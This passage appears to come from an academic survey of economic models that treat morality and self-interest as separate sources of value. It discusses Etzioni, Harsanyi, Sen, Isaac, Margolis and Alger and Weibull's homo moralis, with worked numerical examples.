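If morality deserves its own utility, perhaps beauty, honour and curiosity do too. In 1986 Etzioni discussed the worry, under the name "conceptual anarchy", that utilities would multiply until theorists had to look for a common denominator and so returned to a single overarching utility. He thought this worry unfounded, although he allowed that a few more utilities might prove necessary. In *The Moral Dimension* he used only two, for the sake of parsimony.

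Etzioni's contrast between a film and a dinner suggests a way to limit the number of utilities. Films and dinners don't need separate utilities, because someone torn between them is only comparing pleasures. Morality needs its own because it conflicts with pleasure in a different way, as when Clara wants one thing but believes she ought to do another. Most new candidates would fail this test. Curiosity, for instance, would usually count as another pleasure.

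Having several sources of value also doesn't force anyone to look for a common denominator. A plant's growth depends on both light and water, although light isn't a kind of water. But a botanist who wants to predict how tall the plant will grow needs to know how light and water combine, and anyone who wants to predict what Clara will do needs to know how her sources of value combine.

### How pleasure and morality act together

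Etzioni argued that pleasure and moral commitment both influence what people do, a view he called codetermination. Their relative strength varies between people, societies and periods of history. He thought people seek a balance between the two rather than maximizing either. If Clara maximized pleasure, she would visit only when she had nothing more enjoyable to do, and if she maximized morality, she might never see a film while anyone she knew was ill. Like most people, she does some of each, and she may feel torn whichever she chooses. Etzioni called such a person a "moral wrestler".

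Etzioni also thought that values and emotions, which he called normative-affective factors, determine much of a decision before any calculation starts. In the usual economic picture, by contrast, people list their options, gather facts and work out which option is best. Scharpf (1990), in *Amitai Etzioni*, a review of *The Moral Dimension*, quotes the book's claim that most choices, including economic ones, rest largely or completely on normative-affective factors. The claim covers people's choice of means as well as goals.

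Values and emotions rule some options out. Clara could go to the film and tell her friend that she has a cold, but it doesn't cross her mind to lie to someone in hospital. Values and emotions also affect how people see other options. When her friend sends a message that she needn't come, Clara reads it as politeness, though she would have taken the same message from a colleague at face value. People choose among the remaining options by calculation, as Clara does when she compares the bus with a taxi and takes the bus because it is cheaper. But values also determine where calculation is acceptable, since it would seem cold to work out the cost per minute of her friend's company.

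Some of this fits the rules for combining S and G. Ruling out an option works like a constraint, and the bus fare is ordinary economics. Colouring is harder to fit because it changes what Clara believes about her options. A model that weighs S against G usually takes those beliefs as given, so it would need another part to explain why she misread the message, if she did.

Etzioni kept the number of categories small partly by putting values and emotions into one. Scharpf, who admired the book and shared its aims, had doubts about this grouping. He saw "worlds of difference" between acting on a conviction, following a convention and being overwhelmed by emotion. Clara's example supports him. Her affection for her friend and her belief that friends should visit both draw her to the hospital, but if she also dreads hospitals, that emotion draws her to the cinema. We therefore can't predict her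 choice just from knowing that normative-affective factors will dominate it.

### The evidence

Etzioni supported his view with studies of helping, cooperation, crime and taxes. They included experiments by Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames, who tested whether people free ride when only their conscience stops them. *Economists Free Ride, Does Anyone Else?* (Marwell and Ames, 1981) reviews the whole series.

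In the basic version, 32 high school students in Madison, Wisconsin, took part by telephone and mail. Each received 225 tokens to invest and believed they were in a group of 80. A token in the "individual exchange" earned its owner one cent. A token in the "group exchange" earned about 2.2 cents, which all 80 members shared equally whether or not they had contributed, so the contributor got back only about 0.03 cents. If everybody put all their tokens into the group exchange, each would earn $4.95, compared with $2.25 if everybody kept them. But a student who kept everything while the others gave everything would earn $6.65.

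On average, the students put 42% of their tokens into the group exchange. Marwell and Ames had sent a variant of the experiment to a panel of experts, nearly all of them economists. Of the six who made predictions, five said theory predicted that people would contribute nothing or almost nothing. The experts' own guesses averaged about 20%. In that variant, the students contributed 51%.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since 32 students who had already taken part once contributed 47% when they played again for double the money. Raising the stakes fivefold may have made more difference. Contributions were then 28% to 35%, depending on the method of analysis, although problems with new interviewers make this result less certain.

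These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that nearly everyone free rides, especially because Marwell and Ames had tried to remove social pressure to contribute. They are weaker evidence for a separate moral source of value. A student who valued a cent for someone else as much as about 0.45 cents for themselves would have put every token into the group exchange, and a single utility function that includes other people's earnings can describe that student. Etzioni puts more weight on Marwell and Ames's further finding that norms such as fairness strongly influenced how much people gave.

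Some of his other evidence concerns altruism more than duty. In an experiment by John Dovidio and colleagues, people helped more when their help relieved a person's main problem than when it solved an unrelated one. Dovidio's team had set out to show that helpers act for selfish reasons, but changed their minds after seeing the result. If helpers only wanted to feel good about themselves, either kind of help should have satisfied them. But the result fits interdependent utility well, because people who care about someone's welfare will want to fix that person's main problem.

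Shalom Schwartz's study of bone marrow donation comes closer to affirmation, since the recipients were strangers and the operation is painful. Schwartz found that 59% of people said they were willing to donate, and only 5% refused even a blood test for compatibility. But saying yes is much easier than having the operation, so the 59% is better evidence of what people thought they ought to do than of what they would have done.

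Harold Grasmick and Donald Green's 1981 study of crime best fits codetermination because it measured moral commitment and self-interest separately. They asked people which of various offences they had committed and which they expected to commit. They also asked how wrong each act was, how likely the police were to arrest them for it, and how big a problem the punishment would be. The table gives the correlations that Etzioni reports. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relationship, and −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which offending falls as the factor rises.

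| | Past offences | Expected future offences |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the acts are | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Perceived chance of arrest | −0.34 | −0.24 |
| Perceived severity of punishment | −0.27 | −0.30 |

All three factors were associated with less crime, and moral commitment had the strongest relationship in both columns. Alone, it accounts for about 30% of the variation in expected offending, compared with 9% for severity and 6% for the chance of arrest. But the data are all self-reported, and some of the influence could run the other way. Someone who has shoplifted for years may have come to think that it isn't very wrong. The results would also fit a single utility function that subtracts one amount for punishment and another for doing wrong.

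Etzioni's account also helps explain why people vote in safe seats, which was a problem for Margolis's equation. A duty to vote doesn't have to depend on what the vote achieves. Etzioni cites a study by Stephen Knack in which a sense of civic duty was the key to turnout among citizens without strong ties to a party or interest group. But if duty were the only motive, people should be just as keen to vote when the result is certain as when it is close. Codetermination allows both duty and the closeness of the race to matter, but it doesn't specify how much each one does.

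### The missing rule

A formal model would need a measure of each source of value that is independent of the choice itself, a rule for combining the two sources, and an account of how that rule varies between people and occasions. Surveys like Grasmick and Green's partly provide the measures. Etzioni gives no rule for combining the sources and only sketches how the balance between them changes.

He can still make some predictions. If Clara's sense of duty to her friends grows stronger and nothing else changes, she should visit more often. If the hospital moves to the other side of the city, she should visit less. But he can predict only the direction of the change, not whether she will visit tonight or how much further away the hospital would have to be before she stopped going.

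They also leave open what happens if she visited yesterday as well. In Margolis's model, yesterday's visit raises W and makes the film more likely. On Etzioni's view, it might have that effect, or it might strengthen her commitment and make another visit more likely. He comes closest to a law when he remarks that the pursuit of pleasure sustains itself, while affirmation tends to decay unless families, communities and leaders reinforce it. This suggests that, without such reinforcement, the balance will drift toward pleasure over the years, but it doesn't indicate how fast.

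Without a rule for which source of value prevails, Etzioni can explain any choice after the fact, the same fault he found in X-utility. If Clara visits, he can say that morality was stronger that night, and if she goes to the film, he can say that pleasure was. He can avoid this only by measuring her commitments beforehand, as Grasmick and Green tried to do, and predicting from them what she will do.

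Scharpf thought the book fell short of its own aims here. Etzioni had accepted that "you cannot beat a theory with nothing", and he wanted a new paradigm that would predict more than standard economics. In Scharpf's view, the strength of standard economics is that it makes many predictions from very little data. It assumes that people pursue their own interests and know the facts, so an economist often needs only quantities and prices. Those predictions are frequently wrong, but anyone using Etzioni's approach must first find out about people's ethics, the norms around them and their emotional state.

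Many sociologists were already used to collecting such data, but they didn't take up the book either. Beckert (2008), in *The road not taken*, found its main point about selfishness and community compelling, and suggested several reasons why economic sociologists had neglected it. One was that Etzioni mixed his account of how people behave in the economy with his views on how a good society should organize it.

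One of Etzioni's later examples suggests what a rule for the balance might look like. During a drought in California, homeowners used less water after an email compared their use with their neighbours', and the reduction was as large as a 10% price increase would have produced. Researchers can therefore compare the effect of a social norm with that of a price, at least for water in one place at one time. The email may have worked through embarrassment more than moral conviction, and nobody could use the figure to predict whether Clara will visit her friend. Researchers would need similar estimates for many norms and settings before they could say much about the balance in general.

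## Harsanyi and Sen on separate rankings without a trade-off rule

Etzioni wanted to predict behaviour, so the lack of a rule for balancing pleasure against morality was a serious gap in his theory. John Harsanyi and Amartya Sen also gave each person more than one ranking without a rule for trading them off, but prediction mattered less to them. Harsanyi wanted to define a moral judgement, and Sen thought economists were using a single ranking for too many purposes.

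### Harsanyi's two sets of preferences

Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955) distinguishes a person's subjective preferences from their ethical preferences. Subjective preferences are what the person actually prefers, out of self-interest or for any other reason. Ethical preferences are what the person would prefer on impersonal, social grounds alone.

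A later essay of Harsanyi's, which appears in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), has the example of a millionaire who prefers capitalism because it has made him rich, while socialism would probably have made him a badly paid official. That may be quite reasonable, but nobody would call it a moral judgement. To make one, he has to compare the two systems as if he had an equal chance of ending up in any social position. If there are n positions, with utilities U1 to Un, each has a probability of 1/n, and his expected utility is

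W = (U1 + U2 + … + Un) / n

which is the average utility in that society. Suppose three people would have utilities of 9, 2 and 1 under one system and 5 each under another. The person with 9 prefers the unequal system for himself, but has to judge the equal one morally better, by 5 to 4.

This calculation requires a common scale for different people's utilities. Harsanyi thought people compare each other's utilities all the time, by imagining themselves in somebody else's position with that person's tastes. For example, a family with one nut left at the end of a trip has to work out who needs it most.

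Ethical preferences do not determine what the millionaire will do, and a millionaire who admits that the other system is better can still campaign against it. Harsanyi wrote that ethical preferences may not have much influence on everyday behaviour, and that they guide people's thinking in the "possibly very rare" moments when they force themselves to be impartial.

Harsanyi's subjective and ethical preferences differ from Margolis's S and G. Most people's subjective preferences include extra concern for family and friends, so they are broader than S. Ethical preferences are narrower than G because they always count everyone's interests equally, while a person's G can contain any view of what is good for the group. Harsanyi expected people to arrive at the same ethical preferences if they agreed about the facts and about how to compare utilities.

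The blog post *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) objects that Harsanyi gives people no basis for choosing when the two rankings conflict. He may not need to provide one if subjective preferences include preferences held for any reason, since they then already contain whatever influence morality has on the person, who simply acts on them. But this leaves the size of that influence unexplained. Harsanyi did have a view about how some conflicts *ought* to end. According to Fleurbaey, Salles and Weymark, in *Justice, Political Liberalism, and Utilitarianism*, he generally favoured finite trade-offs between values but allowed moral duties absolute priority over nonmoral interests. That priority is a rule for how people should behave, and the millionaire may not follow it.

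### Sympathy and commitment

In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished sympathy from commitment, two kinds of concern for others that economists tended to conflate. If knowing that other people are being tortured makes you sick, you feel sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, you have a commitment.

Sen called action based on sympathy "in an important sense egoistic", because sympathetic people share others' pleasure and pain, and so benefit themselves when they help others. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, points out that benefiting themselves needn't be their aim. For example, Clara may feel better when her friend in hospital does, although all she wanted was for her friend to feel better. Sympathy of this kind is much the same as Becker's altruism, and an ordinary utility function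 can include it.

Commitment is harder to include because it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". People who act on a commitment may know that another option would leave them better off, even counting the pleasures and pains of sympathy. In *Beyond Homo Economicus*, Anderson (2000) mentions that people can repay a debt to someone they hate because they feel it is their duty. If the lender cannot enforce the debt, neither sympathy nor fear explains the payment.

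But commitment doesn't have to involve a loss. Peacock argues that the person's reason for choosing sets it apart, not the effect on their welfare. If Clara visits the hospital out of duty and enjoys the afternoon, she has still acted on a commitment, as long as she would have gone even if she weren't going to enjoy it. Commitment is close to Etzioni's affirmation, though Sen doesn't tie it to any special feeling.

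People can also be committed to quite a small group. Sen mentions neighbourhoods, social classes and the solidarity on each side of a wage dispute. A bus driver, for example, might stay on strike with her colleagues even though she would be better off going back to work and suspects that the strike harms the city more than it helps the drivers. Her reason for striking is neither her own welfare nor impartial concern for everyone, so it has no clear place in Harsanyi's scheme. It counts as a subjective preference if that means whatever she acts on, but not if it means her view of her own welfare. Sen thought Harsanyi had left the meaning of the term ambiguous.

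### One ranking for three purposes

The bus driver has at least three rankings of her options. Going back to work comes first for her own welfare, persuading the union to accept the employer's offer comes first in her impartial judgement, and staying on strike comes first in the ranking that describes her choices. Sen's main objection to standard theory is that economists give a person one ranking and use it to represent her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. When these differ, a single ranking can accurately represent only one of them.

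The theory of revealed preference, in which economists infer preferences from choices alone, makes this easy to overlook. Like the X-utility that Etzioni criticized, it fits anyone whose choices are consistent, whether egoist or saint. Sen compares this reliance on choice to an exam question he once faced at Calcutta University, where candidates had to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and then answer, "Whom would you choose?"

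Sen worried that the economist would then mistake the driver's presence on the picket line for evidence that the strike is good for her. He thought that a person who had no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

### A prisoner's dilemma with three rankings

Sen wanted a theory with more structure and proposed the meta-ranking, or ranking of rankings. He presented the idea at a conference in Bristol in 1972, developed it in *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (Sen, 1974), and applied it to the prisoner's dilemma.

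For example, suppose Ana and Ben fish the same lake and have agreed on a catch limit that neither can enforce. The table gives their incomes for the season in thousands of dollars, with Ana's first.

| | Ben keeps to the limit | Ben overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana keeps to the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ana overfishes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Ana earns $1,000 more by overfishing, whatever Ben does, and the same is true of Ben. If each cares only about their own income, both overfish and earn $2,000 each, although each would have earned $3,000 if neither had overfished.

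Ana actually ranks the four outcomes by her income. The next table compares this ranking with two others that Sen considered more moral.

| | Actual ranking | Assurance ranking | Other-regarding ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the limit | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Only Ana overfishes | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Both overfish | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| Only Ana keeps to the limit | 4th | 4th | 2nd |

With the assurance ranking, Ana wants to keep to the limit if Ben does, but not otherwise, while with the other-regarding ranking she wants to keep to it whatever he does. The other-regarding ranking is closer to Harsanyi's impartial judgement than to pure self-sacrifice. If income stands in for utility, the average is 3 when both keep to the limit, 2.5 when one does and 2 when neither does. Someone who cared only about Ben's income would most like to be the only one who kept to the limit.

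In this case, the moral meta-ranking puts the other-regarding ranking first, the assurance ranking second and the actual ranking last. There are 24 ways to rank four outcomes without ties, and Sen didn't require a meta-ranking to cover them all. Even with a partial one, Ana can judge that the assurance ranking is better than her own but not the best. Harsanyi's single ethical ranking doesn't allow such intermediate judgements.

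Now suppose Ana and Ben still have their actual rankings, but each acts as if they had the other-regarding one. They both keep to the limit and earn $3,000 instead of $2,000, which moves them from third place to second in their *actual* rankings. They get the same result by acting on the assurance ranking, provided each trusts the other to keep to the limit.

This doesn't prove that a self-interested person should be moral. If Ana acts on the other-regarding ranking and Ben doesn't, she earns only $1,000. If both act on it, she could still make another $1,000 by overfishing. Sen's reasoning is roughly Kantian. Ana asks which ranking she would like Ben to have, then considers acting on it herself. If she cares only about her own income, she can answer the question and still overfish.

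The assurance ranking also supports cooperation less reliably in large groups. Hammond (2008), in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules*, describes a many-player version in which cooperating is the best choice only if everyone else cooperates. If each of 100 boats on the lake independently has a 99% chance of keeping to the limit, the chance that all 99 of Ana's neighbours do so is only about 37%. People with other-regarding rankings don't need this assurance, but they may cooperate more than is useful. Hammond notes that it is rarely best for every citizen to vote, because beyond some point the burden of another vote outweighs its benefit.

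Hammond is more interested in changing the players' beliefs than their rankings. Some people act as if their own choice affected what others do, although they know it doesn't. If Ana acts as if Ben will do whatever she does, she compares $3,000 with $2,000 and keeps to the limit, even though she cares only about her income.

People often cooperate in experiments of this kind. Sen quotes the game theorists Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, who concluded that ordinary players weren't sophisticated enough to find the only defensible strategy, and that this shortcoming saved them from losing. Sen suggests that the players might instead be more sophisticated than the theory allows. Cooperation alone can't show which explanation is right, since a confused player and a committed one may make the same choice.

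Anderson describes later experiments by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter in which players acting as firms offered wages above the value of the effort they could enforce. Players acting as workers responded with considerably more effort than they had to, and firms paid to punish even shirkers they would never meet again. This looks more like the assurance ranking than the other-regarding one, because people's cooperation depended on how others treated them.

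### Doing without an allocation rule

Sen's account doesn't predict whether Ana will overfish. The meta-ranking orders her rankings by how moral she thinks they are, but she can put the other-regarding ranking at the top and still act on the one at the bottom. In one of Sen's examples, the ranking that matches a person's actual choices comes second, below the most moral ranking but above the one that pursues their own welfare. A model that weighs S against G could give the same person a middling weight, and could also predict how large a bribe or how great a need would change their mind. Sen accepted that he had offered a structure people could use to build different theories, rather than a theory.

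Without a trade-off rule, Sen doesn't need a common scale for welfare and morality, and he isn't limited to two standards. He can also describe what people think of their own compromises. Two donors may each give $10 and put the same relative weight on S and G, but one thinks $10 is plenty and the other is ashamed of giving so little. Meta-rankings can express this difference. They also apply outside morality, as when someone wishes they liked vegetarian food more, or an addict who wants heroin would prefer not to want it.

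A trade-off may also be the wrong way to represent some moral motives. In *The Reasonable and the Rational Capacities in Political Analysis*, Clements and Hauptmann (2002) follow the philosopher John Rawls in separating people's pursuit of their own good from their sense of what is right, which works by applying principles. They illustrate this with the difference between disappointment and resentment. Ben is disappointed if a storm costs him $2,000, but resentful if Ana costs him the same amount by breaking their agreement. This supports treating morality as a constraint, but a constraint is also an allocation rule, and someone still has to specify when it applies and whether a large enough loss would override it.

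All this takes more information than economists usually collect. Ana's choices reveal at most the ranking she acts on, so Sen thought researchers would also have to rely on introspection and conversation. In one method he described, a researcher asks her to rank her options by her own welfare, and then asks which of several other rankings come closest to that one, as police ask a witness which photograph looks most like the suspect. Reversing a strong preference should take a ranking further from hers than reversing a weak one, so her answers would gradually reveal how strong each preference is. The method could supply a scale for her welfare, but not the rate at which she trades welfare against morality, and it depends on her honesty and self-knowledge.

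### Is commitment only another preference?

The main objection to commitment is that people who act on it are still acting on their own preferences. Nobody forced the bus driver to strike, so if she did, she must on balance have preferred to, and a single ranking that includes loyalty to her colleagues describes her well.

Sen can accept this if "preference" means whatever ranking fits a person's choices, since he saw no reason why committed people would choose inconsistently. But economists also use preferences to measure welfare. If the driver gives up $500 in wages, an analyst may record that striking was worth at least $500 to her. On Sen's account, she may be $500 worse off, even if her commitment is called a preference.

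A stronger form of the objection starts from the standard philosophical account of action, on which people do things on purpose because they have a goal and believe that the action will serve it. The driver's goal could be to stand by her colleagues, even if this makes her life worse. Sen later denied that committed people are always pursuing goals of their own, since they may follow a rule that limits how far they pursue them. Peacock notes in *Conclusion* that Sen describes such cases in terms strikingly similar to those for acting on an as-if ranking. Ana and Ben each want a higher income, but they follow a rule that neither would follow for their own income alone.

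The critic can answer that keeping agreements has become another of Ana's goals. Sen's reply is less decisive here than it was about welfare, because almost any rule a person follows can be redescribed as a goal. But the critic still has to distinguish this goal from Ana's wish for a higher income, which was her reason for making the agreement with Ben.

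## The case for a single utility function

A critic of Sen can redescribe Ana's promise to keep to the catch limit as one more of her goals. Some economists think such a redescription is always possible. They argue that if a person resolves conflicts between self-interest and morality consistently, one utility function can describe the result, and a second function adds nothing.

### Brennan, Lutz and Isaac

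Brennan (1989), in *A Methodological Assessment of Multiple Utility Frameworks*, uses the term "single utility assumption" for the idea that a person can rank all their possible actions. He sees two attractions in it. First, it is hard to say what choosing would mean for someone who couldn't rank the alternatives in some way. Second, economists like to ask whether a change makes anyone better off without making others worse off. They can do this only if they can compare the situations before and after, and if people's choices show what is best for them.

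One of these attractions can fail without the others failing. Sen's bus driver ranks striking above going back to work, so she is a counterexample only to the idea that choices show what is best for the chooser.

According to Isaac, Brennan was among those who argued that multiple utilities gain nothing over adding moral considerations to an ordinary utility function. The economist Mark Lutz, who thought of each individual as a dual self, disagreed. In *The Problem with Utility*, Minkler (1997) groups Lutz (1993) with Etzioni among those who wanted separate preferences for pleasure and morality because a single function leaves out the conflict between them. Lutz's comment, *The Utility of Multiple Utility*, also cites the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's work on people's desires about their own desires, an idea similar to Sen's meta-rankings. Brennan (1993) replied in *The Futility of Multiple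 Utility*.

Minkler was also unhappy with standard utility theory, but conceded that nobody had yet offered an adequate model with several utilities. That seems harsh on Margolis, whose model had an explicit rule. But an explicit rule exposes a model to Isaac's argument, published in 1997.

Isaac argues that any theory predicting choices from people's motives must specify what they do when those motives conflict. If people resolve such conflicts consistently, an observer can rank their options, with the chosen ones above the rejected ones. A utility function only assigns numbers to this ranking. So any theory that explains how people reconcile their motives makes those motives commensurable, in the formal sense that one scale can represent them. Isaac doesn't claim that people calculate in common units; an observer can build the scale afterwards.

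A two-utility theorist therefore has to give up either the second function or the ability to predict choices. Margolis states a rule, which lets his two functions be combined into one. Etzioni avoids this by stating no rule, but then he can't predict whether Clara will visit the hospital. Isaac also points out that Etzioni conceded that people are less likely to honour a moral commitment when it requires a large sacrifice, which sounds like an ordinary trade-off, and that a single function might formally be able to incorporate moral motives.

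The argument is weakest where it assumes that people choose consistently. Etzioni thought that people's moral rules often clash, and that the struggle between morality and pleasure can make people worse at pursuing either. If so, their choices may not fit any single ranking. Isaac accepts that this would be a defect in the single-function approach, but he thinks evidence must settle whether choices are inconsistent in this way. He also doubts that two utilities would help, since a theorist who can't explain how they combine can't predict the inconsistencies either.

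Isaac thinks a single utility function can describe how people balance morality and self-interest, but he doesn't think it shows how they ought to balance them. He disagrees with the philosopher John Broome, who held that people who resolve conflicts between the two inconsistently aren't acting on any rational principle. In Isaac's view, someone may have a coherent ethical theory and know exactly how to pursue their own interests, yet have no principle for choosing between the two, and he doubts that reason could supply one.

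### Rewriting the fair-share model

Margolis's model is a good test because its weight moves, so nobody can turn it into a single function just by writing S + θG. In the earlier example, Smith has $100, keeps $90.75 and gives $9.25. He stops where 1 + 8g/s = 0.02s. The same choice maximizes this function:

V(s, g) = 0.02·g·exp(−400/s) + ∫ exp(−400/s)/s ds

Here exp(−400/s) is the number e raised to the power −400/s, and the integral is a function of s whose slope is exp(−400/s)/s.

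To check this, work out what one more dollar adds to V. A dollar given to the group adds

0.02·exp(−400/s)

and a dollar that Smith spends on himself adds

0.02·g·(400/s²)·exp(−400/s) + exp(−400/s)/s

Dividing the second expression by the first cancels the exponentials and leaves

400g/s² + 50/s

This is the slope of V's indifference curves, ignoring the minus sign. It is the number of dollars of giving that would make up for one dollar less for Smith himself. Since Smith can always swap one for the other at a rate of a dollar for a dollar, he stops where the slope is 1. Setting it equal to 1 and multiplying both sides by s/50 gives

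8g/s + 1 = 0.02s

which is Margolis's balance. If Smith keeps less than this, the slope is above 1 and he gains by keeping more. If he keeps more than this, the slope is below 1 and he gains by giving more. So V really is at its maximum there. Income doesn't appear in V, so the same function also gives Smith's choices at every other income.

Margolis's rule fixes only the ratio between the value of a dollar kept and the value of a dollar given, so multiplying both values by the same factor is consistent with the rule. The exponential factor, exp(−400/s), makes the two values the slopes of one surface. A smooth rule always has such a factor when money has only two uses, at least over a limited range, but with three or more uses, one exists only if the choices meet a further consistency condition.

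So far the single function is clearly preferable, because V predicts exactly what S-Smith, G-Smith and W together predict, without using any of them.

The trouble starts when the charity's circumstances change. Suppose a dollar now does an amount of good c, instead of 0.02. The same steps then lead to

V(s, g) = c·g·exp(−8/(cs)) + ∫ exp(−8/(cs))/s ds

When c is 0.02, 8/c is 400. If the need doubles and c rises to 0.04, the 400 has to become 200. An economist who changed only the 0.02 at the front would predict a gift of $13.35, but Smith gives $21.20. It looks as if Smith's tastes have changed, although only the charity's situation has.

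Economists who want stable tastes have to put more into the function than two sums of money. Let b be the total good that the charity does. Then the function

U(s, g, b) = b − 7 ln s − 8g/s

fits Smith's choices whatever the value of c. Moving one more dollar from himself to the charity adds c to b and changes the rest of U by −1/s − 8g/s². These cancel when cs = 1 + 8g/s, which is Margolis's balance again. (The term −7 ln s seems to mean that Smith dislikes spending money on himself. But s and g always add up to his income, so he can't change one without the other, and the terms have to be read together.)

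The function must include both the gift, g, and its effect, b. Without b, it couldn't explain why Smith gives more when the need doubles, because the pairs of s and g he can choose from stay the same. Without g, it would give the wrong result when a gift is wasted. Suppose Smith has already given $5 to a charity that collapsed before it did any good. In Margolis's model the $5 still counts towards his share, so he gives another $4.25. If the function included only s and b, he would choose as if he had an income of $95 and hadn't given anything yet, so he would give another $8.04.

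Isaac illustrates the same difficulty with the consumer boycott. Demand for a brand of beer can fall after news about how the brewery treats its workers, though neither the beer nor its price has changed. A utility function of only beer and money would have to change suddenly to explain the drop. A function that includes the brewery's conduct could stay the same, but economists would then need an observable measure of that conduct and would have to know which norms the drinkers hold. Isaac thinks they should take on this work.

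U also retains more of Margolis's model than V does. Its term for the total good, b, corresponds to goods altruism, and its term for Smith's own gift, g, corresponds to participation altruism. The single function removes the second self, but whoever decides what goes into it still has to distinguish between the two kinds of altruism, as Margolis does.

### Becker's altruism and the warm glow

Economists built functions of this kind independently of Margolis. Banerjee, in *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences*, writes out Becker's altruism for a group whose members pay for a public good:

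Vᵢ = U(xᵢ, P) + α·Σ U(xⱼ, P)

Person i, who is making the choice, spends xᵢ on private goods, and P is the total amount of the public good. U is the private utility each person gets from their own spending and the public good. The sum runs over all the other members, and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight i gives to each of their private utilities relative to i's own. If α is 0.1, a gain in private utility for each of ten others counts as much as an equal gain for i.

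Someone with this function contributes until another dollar of private spending would add as much to their utility as another dollar given to the public good, counting their own benefit from the good in full and everyone else's at the rate α. Banerjee proves that all contributors then have the same private spending. If that level is $40,000, a contributor who earns $50,000 gives $10,000 and one who earns $60,000 gives $20,000. The richer contributor gives more by the full difference in their incomes, much like the Red Cross donor who gave away nearly all of a raise.

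Andreoni's warm glow changes this by adding the person's own gift as a separate argument:

Vᵢ = U(xᵢ, P, gᵢ)

A gift now counts in two ways, since it increases the public good and the donor also values the act of giving. Banerjee mentions pride, social status and simple joy in giving as possible reasons why donors value the act.

The donor who supports a single student shows the difference. With only goods altruism, this donor gave $10 out of $100, and cut the gift to $1 when a stranger also gave the student $10. That donor was maximizing

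9 ln(own spending) + ln(student's spending)

Now suppose that half the concern for the student is really a warm glow, so that the donor maximizes

9 ln(own spending) + ½ ln(student's spending) + ½ ln(own gift)

The donor still gives $10 when there is no stranger, and cuts the gift only to $7.33 when the stranger gives $10. A larger share for the warm glow would make the cut even smaller.

The function U(s, g, b) that reproduces Smith's choices has the same three kinds of argument: private spending, the person's own gift and the good done. Margolis's Smith is therefore a warm-glow giver in form, but the formula doesn't show why g matters to him. He may enjoy giving, want his neighbours to admire him, or believe that he owes a fair share and get no pleasure from paying it.

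### Homo moralis

Becker and Andreoni describe people who care about what happens to others or about what they themselves give. Alger and Weibull (2012), in *Homo Moralis*, write the mixture of self-interest and Kantian morality that they think evolution favours as a utility function. They consider two people who interact and have the same options. Someone they call homo moralis maximizes

(1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x)

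Here x is what the person does and y is what the other person does. The function π gives material payoffs, such as money or food. The person actually gets π(x, y), and would get π(x, x) if the other did x too. The degree of morality, κ, runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the person is the selfish homo oeconomicus of economics textbooks. At 1 the person is homo kantiensis, who does whatever would work best if both did it.

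Suppose that two neighbours look after a shared path. Every hour of work is worth $10 to each of them, whoever does it, and working x hours costs the worker x² dollars in effort, because each hour is more tiring than the last. So

π(x, y) = 10(x + y) − x²

A selfish neighbour works 5 hours, after which another hour would cost more than $10. If both neighbours do this, each gets $75. Homo kantiensis maximizes π(x, x), which is 20x − x², and works 10 hours. If both do this, each gets $100, the most that both can have. Homo moralis falls in between, working 5(1 + κ) hours. If κ is one half, two such neighbours work 7.5 hours each and get $93.75 each.

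Homo moralis differs from Becker's altruist because the other person's payoff doesn't appear in the utility function, and someone with κ at 1 would do the same whatever the other person did. Alger and Weibull write that it is "as if homo moralis is torn between selfishness and morality", which could also describe Margolis's Smith. But they give homo moralis a single utility function and treat such a person as perfectly rational.

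### Why the stable weight equals the degree of assortment

Alger and Weibull derived this function rather than choosing it because it looked moral. They asked which preferences would survive if people with higher material payoffs had more offspring or more imitators, and if nobody could see anyone else's preferences.

The answer depends on who meets whom. Siblings may have inherited the same preferences from a parent, and people often deal with others from the same area, school or religion. Alger and Weibull measure this with an index of assortativity, σ. Imagine that nearly everybody has one type of preference and that a few people with another type appear. A member of the rare type meets another of the same type with probability σ and one of the majority with probability 1 − σ. If the majority does y and the rare type does x, the rare type's average payoff is

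(1 − σ)·π(x, y) + σ·π(x, x)

This is the utility function of homo moralis with σ in place of κ. So when homo moralis makes up the majority and κ equals σ, its members already do what would be best for a rare type. Newcomers can match the majority's payoff only by doing the same thing, and otherwise get less.

If σ is one quarter in the path example, the stable κ is also one quarter, and homo moralis works 6.25 hours. The table compares three possible majorities with a rare type that works 6.25 hours.

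| Hours the majority works | What the majority earns | What the rare type earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $75.00 | $76.56 |
| 6.25 | $85.94 | $85.94 |
| 10 | $100.00 | $114.06 |

A selfish majority loses ground to newcomers who work longer, because the newcomers sometimes meet each other and share the benefit. A Kantian majority earns more than any other majority, but newcomers can do better still by free-riding on its work. Only the majority that works 6.25 hours is safe from newcomers.

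### Morality or plain altruism?

A Becker altruist in the path example, who adds α times the neighbour's payoff to their own, works 5(1 + α) hours. If α equals κ, homo moralis works the same number of hours. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) show in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists* that this match holds more generally. When α, κ and σ are equal and both people do the same thing, the condition for a small change to bring no gain is the same for both types. The types can differ only where larger changes matter, or where people do better by acting differently from each other.

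For example, two neighbours with a burst pipe would each gain $10 if either phoned the plumber, which costs the caller $1. Homo moralis with κ at one half compares what would happen if both phoned with what would happen if neither did, and always phones. When this type is the majority, its members each earn $9. If a few altruists appear, with α and σ also at one half, they phone only about 87% of the time because they know that the neighbour will probably phone. They save $1 the rest of the time and very seldom leave the pipe unrepaired, so they earn about $9.04 on average and spread.

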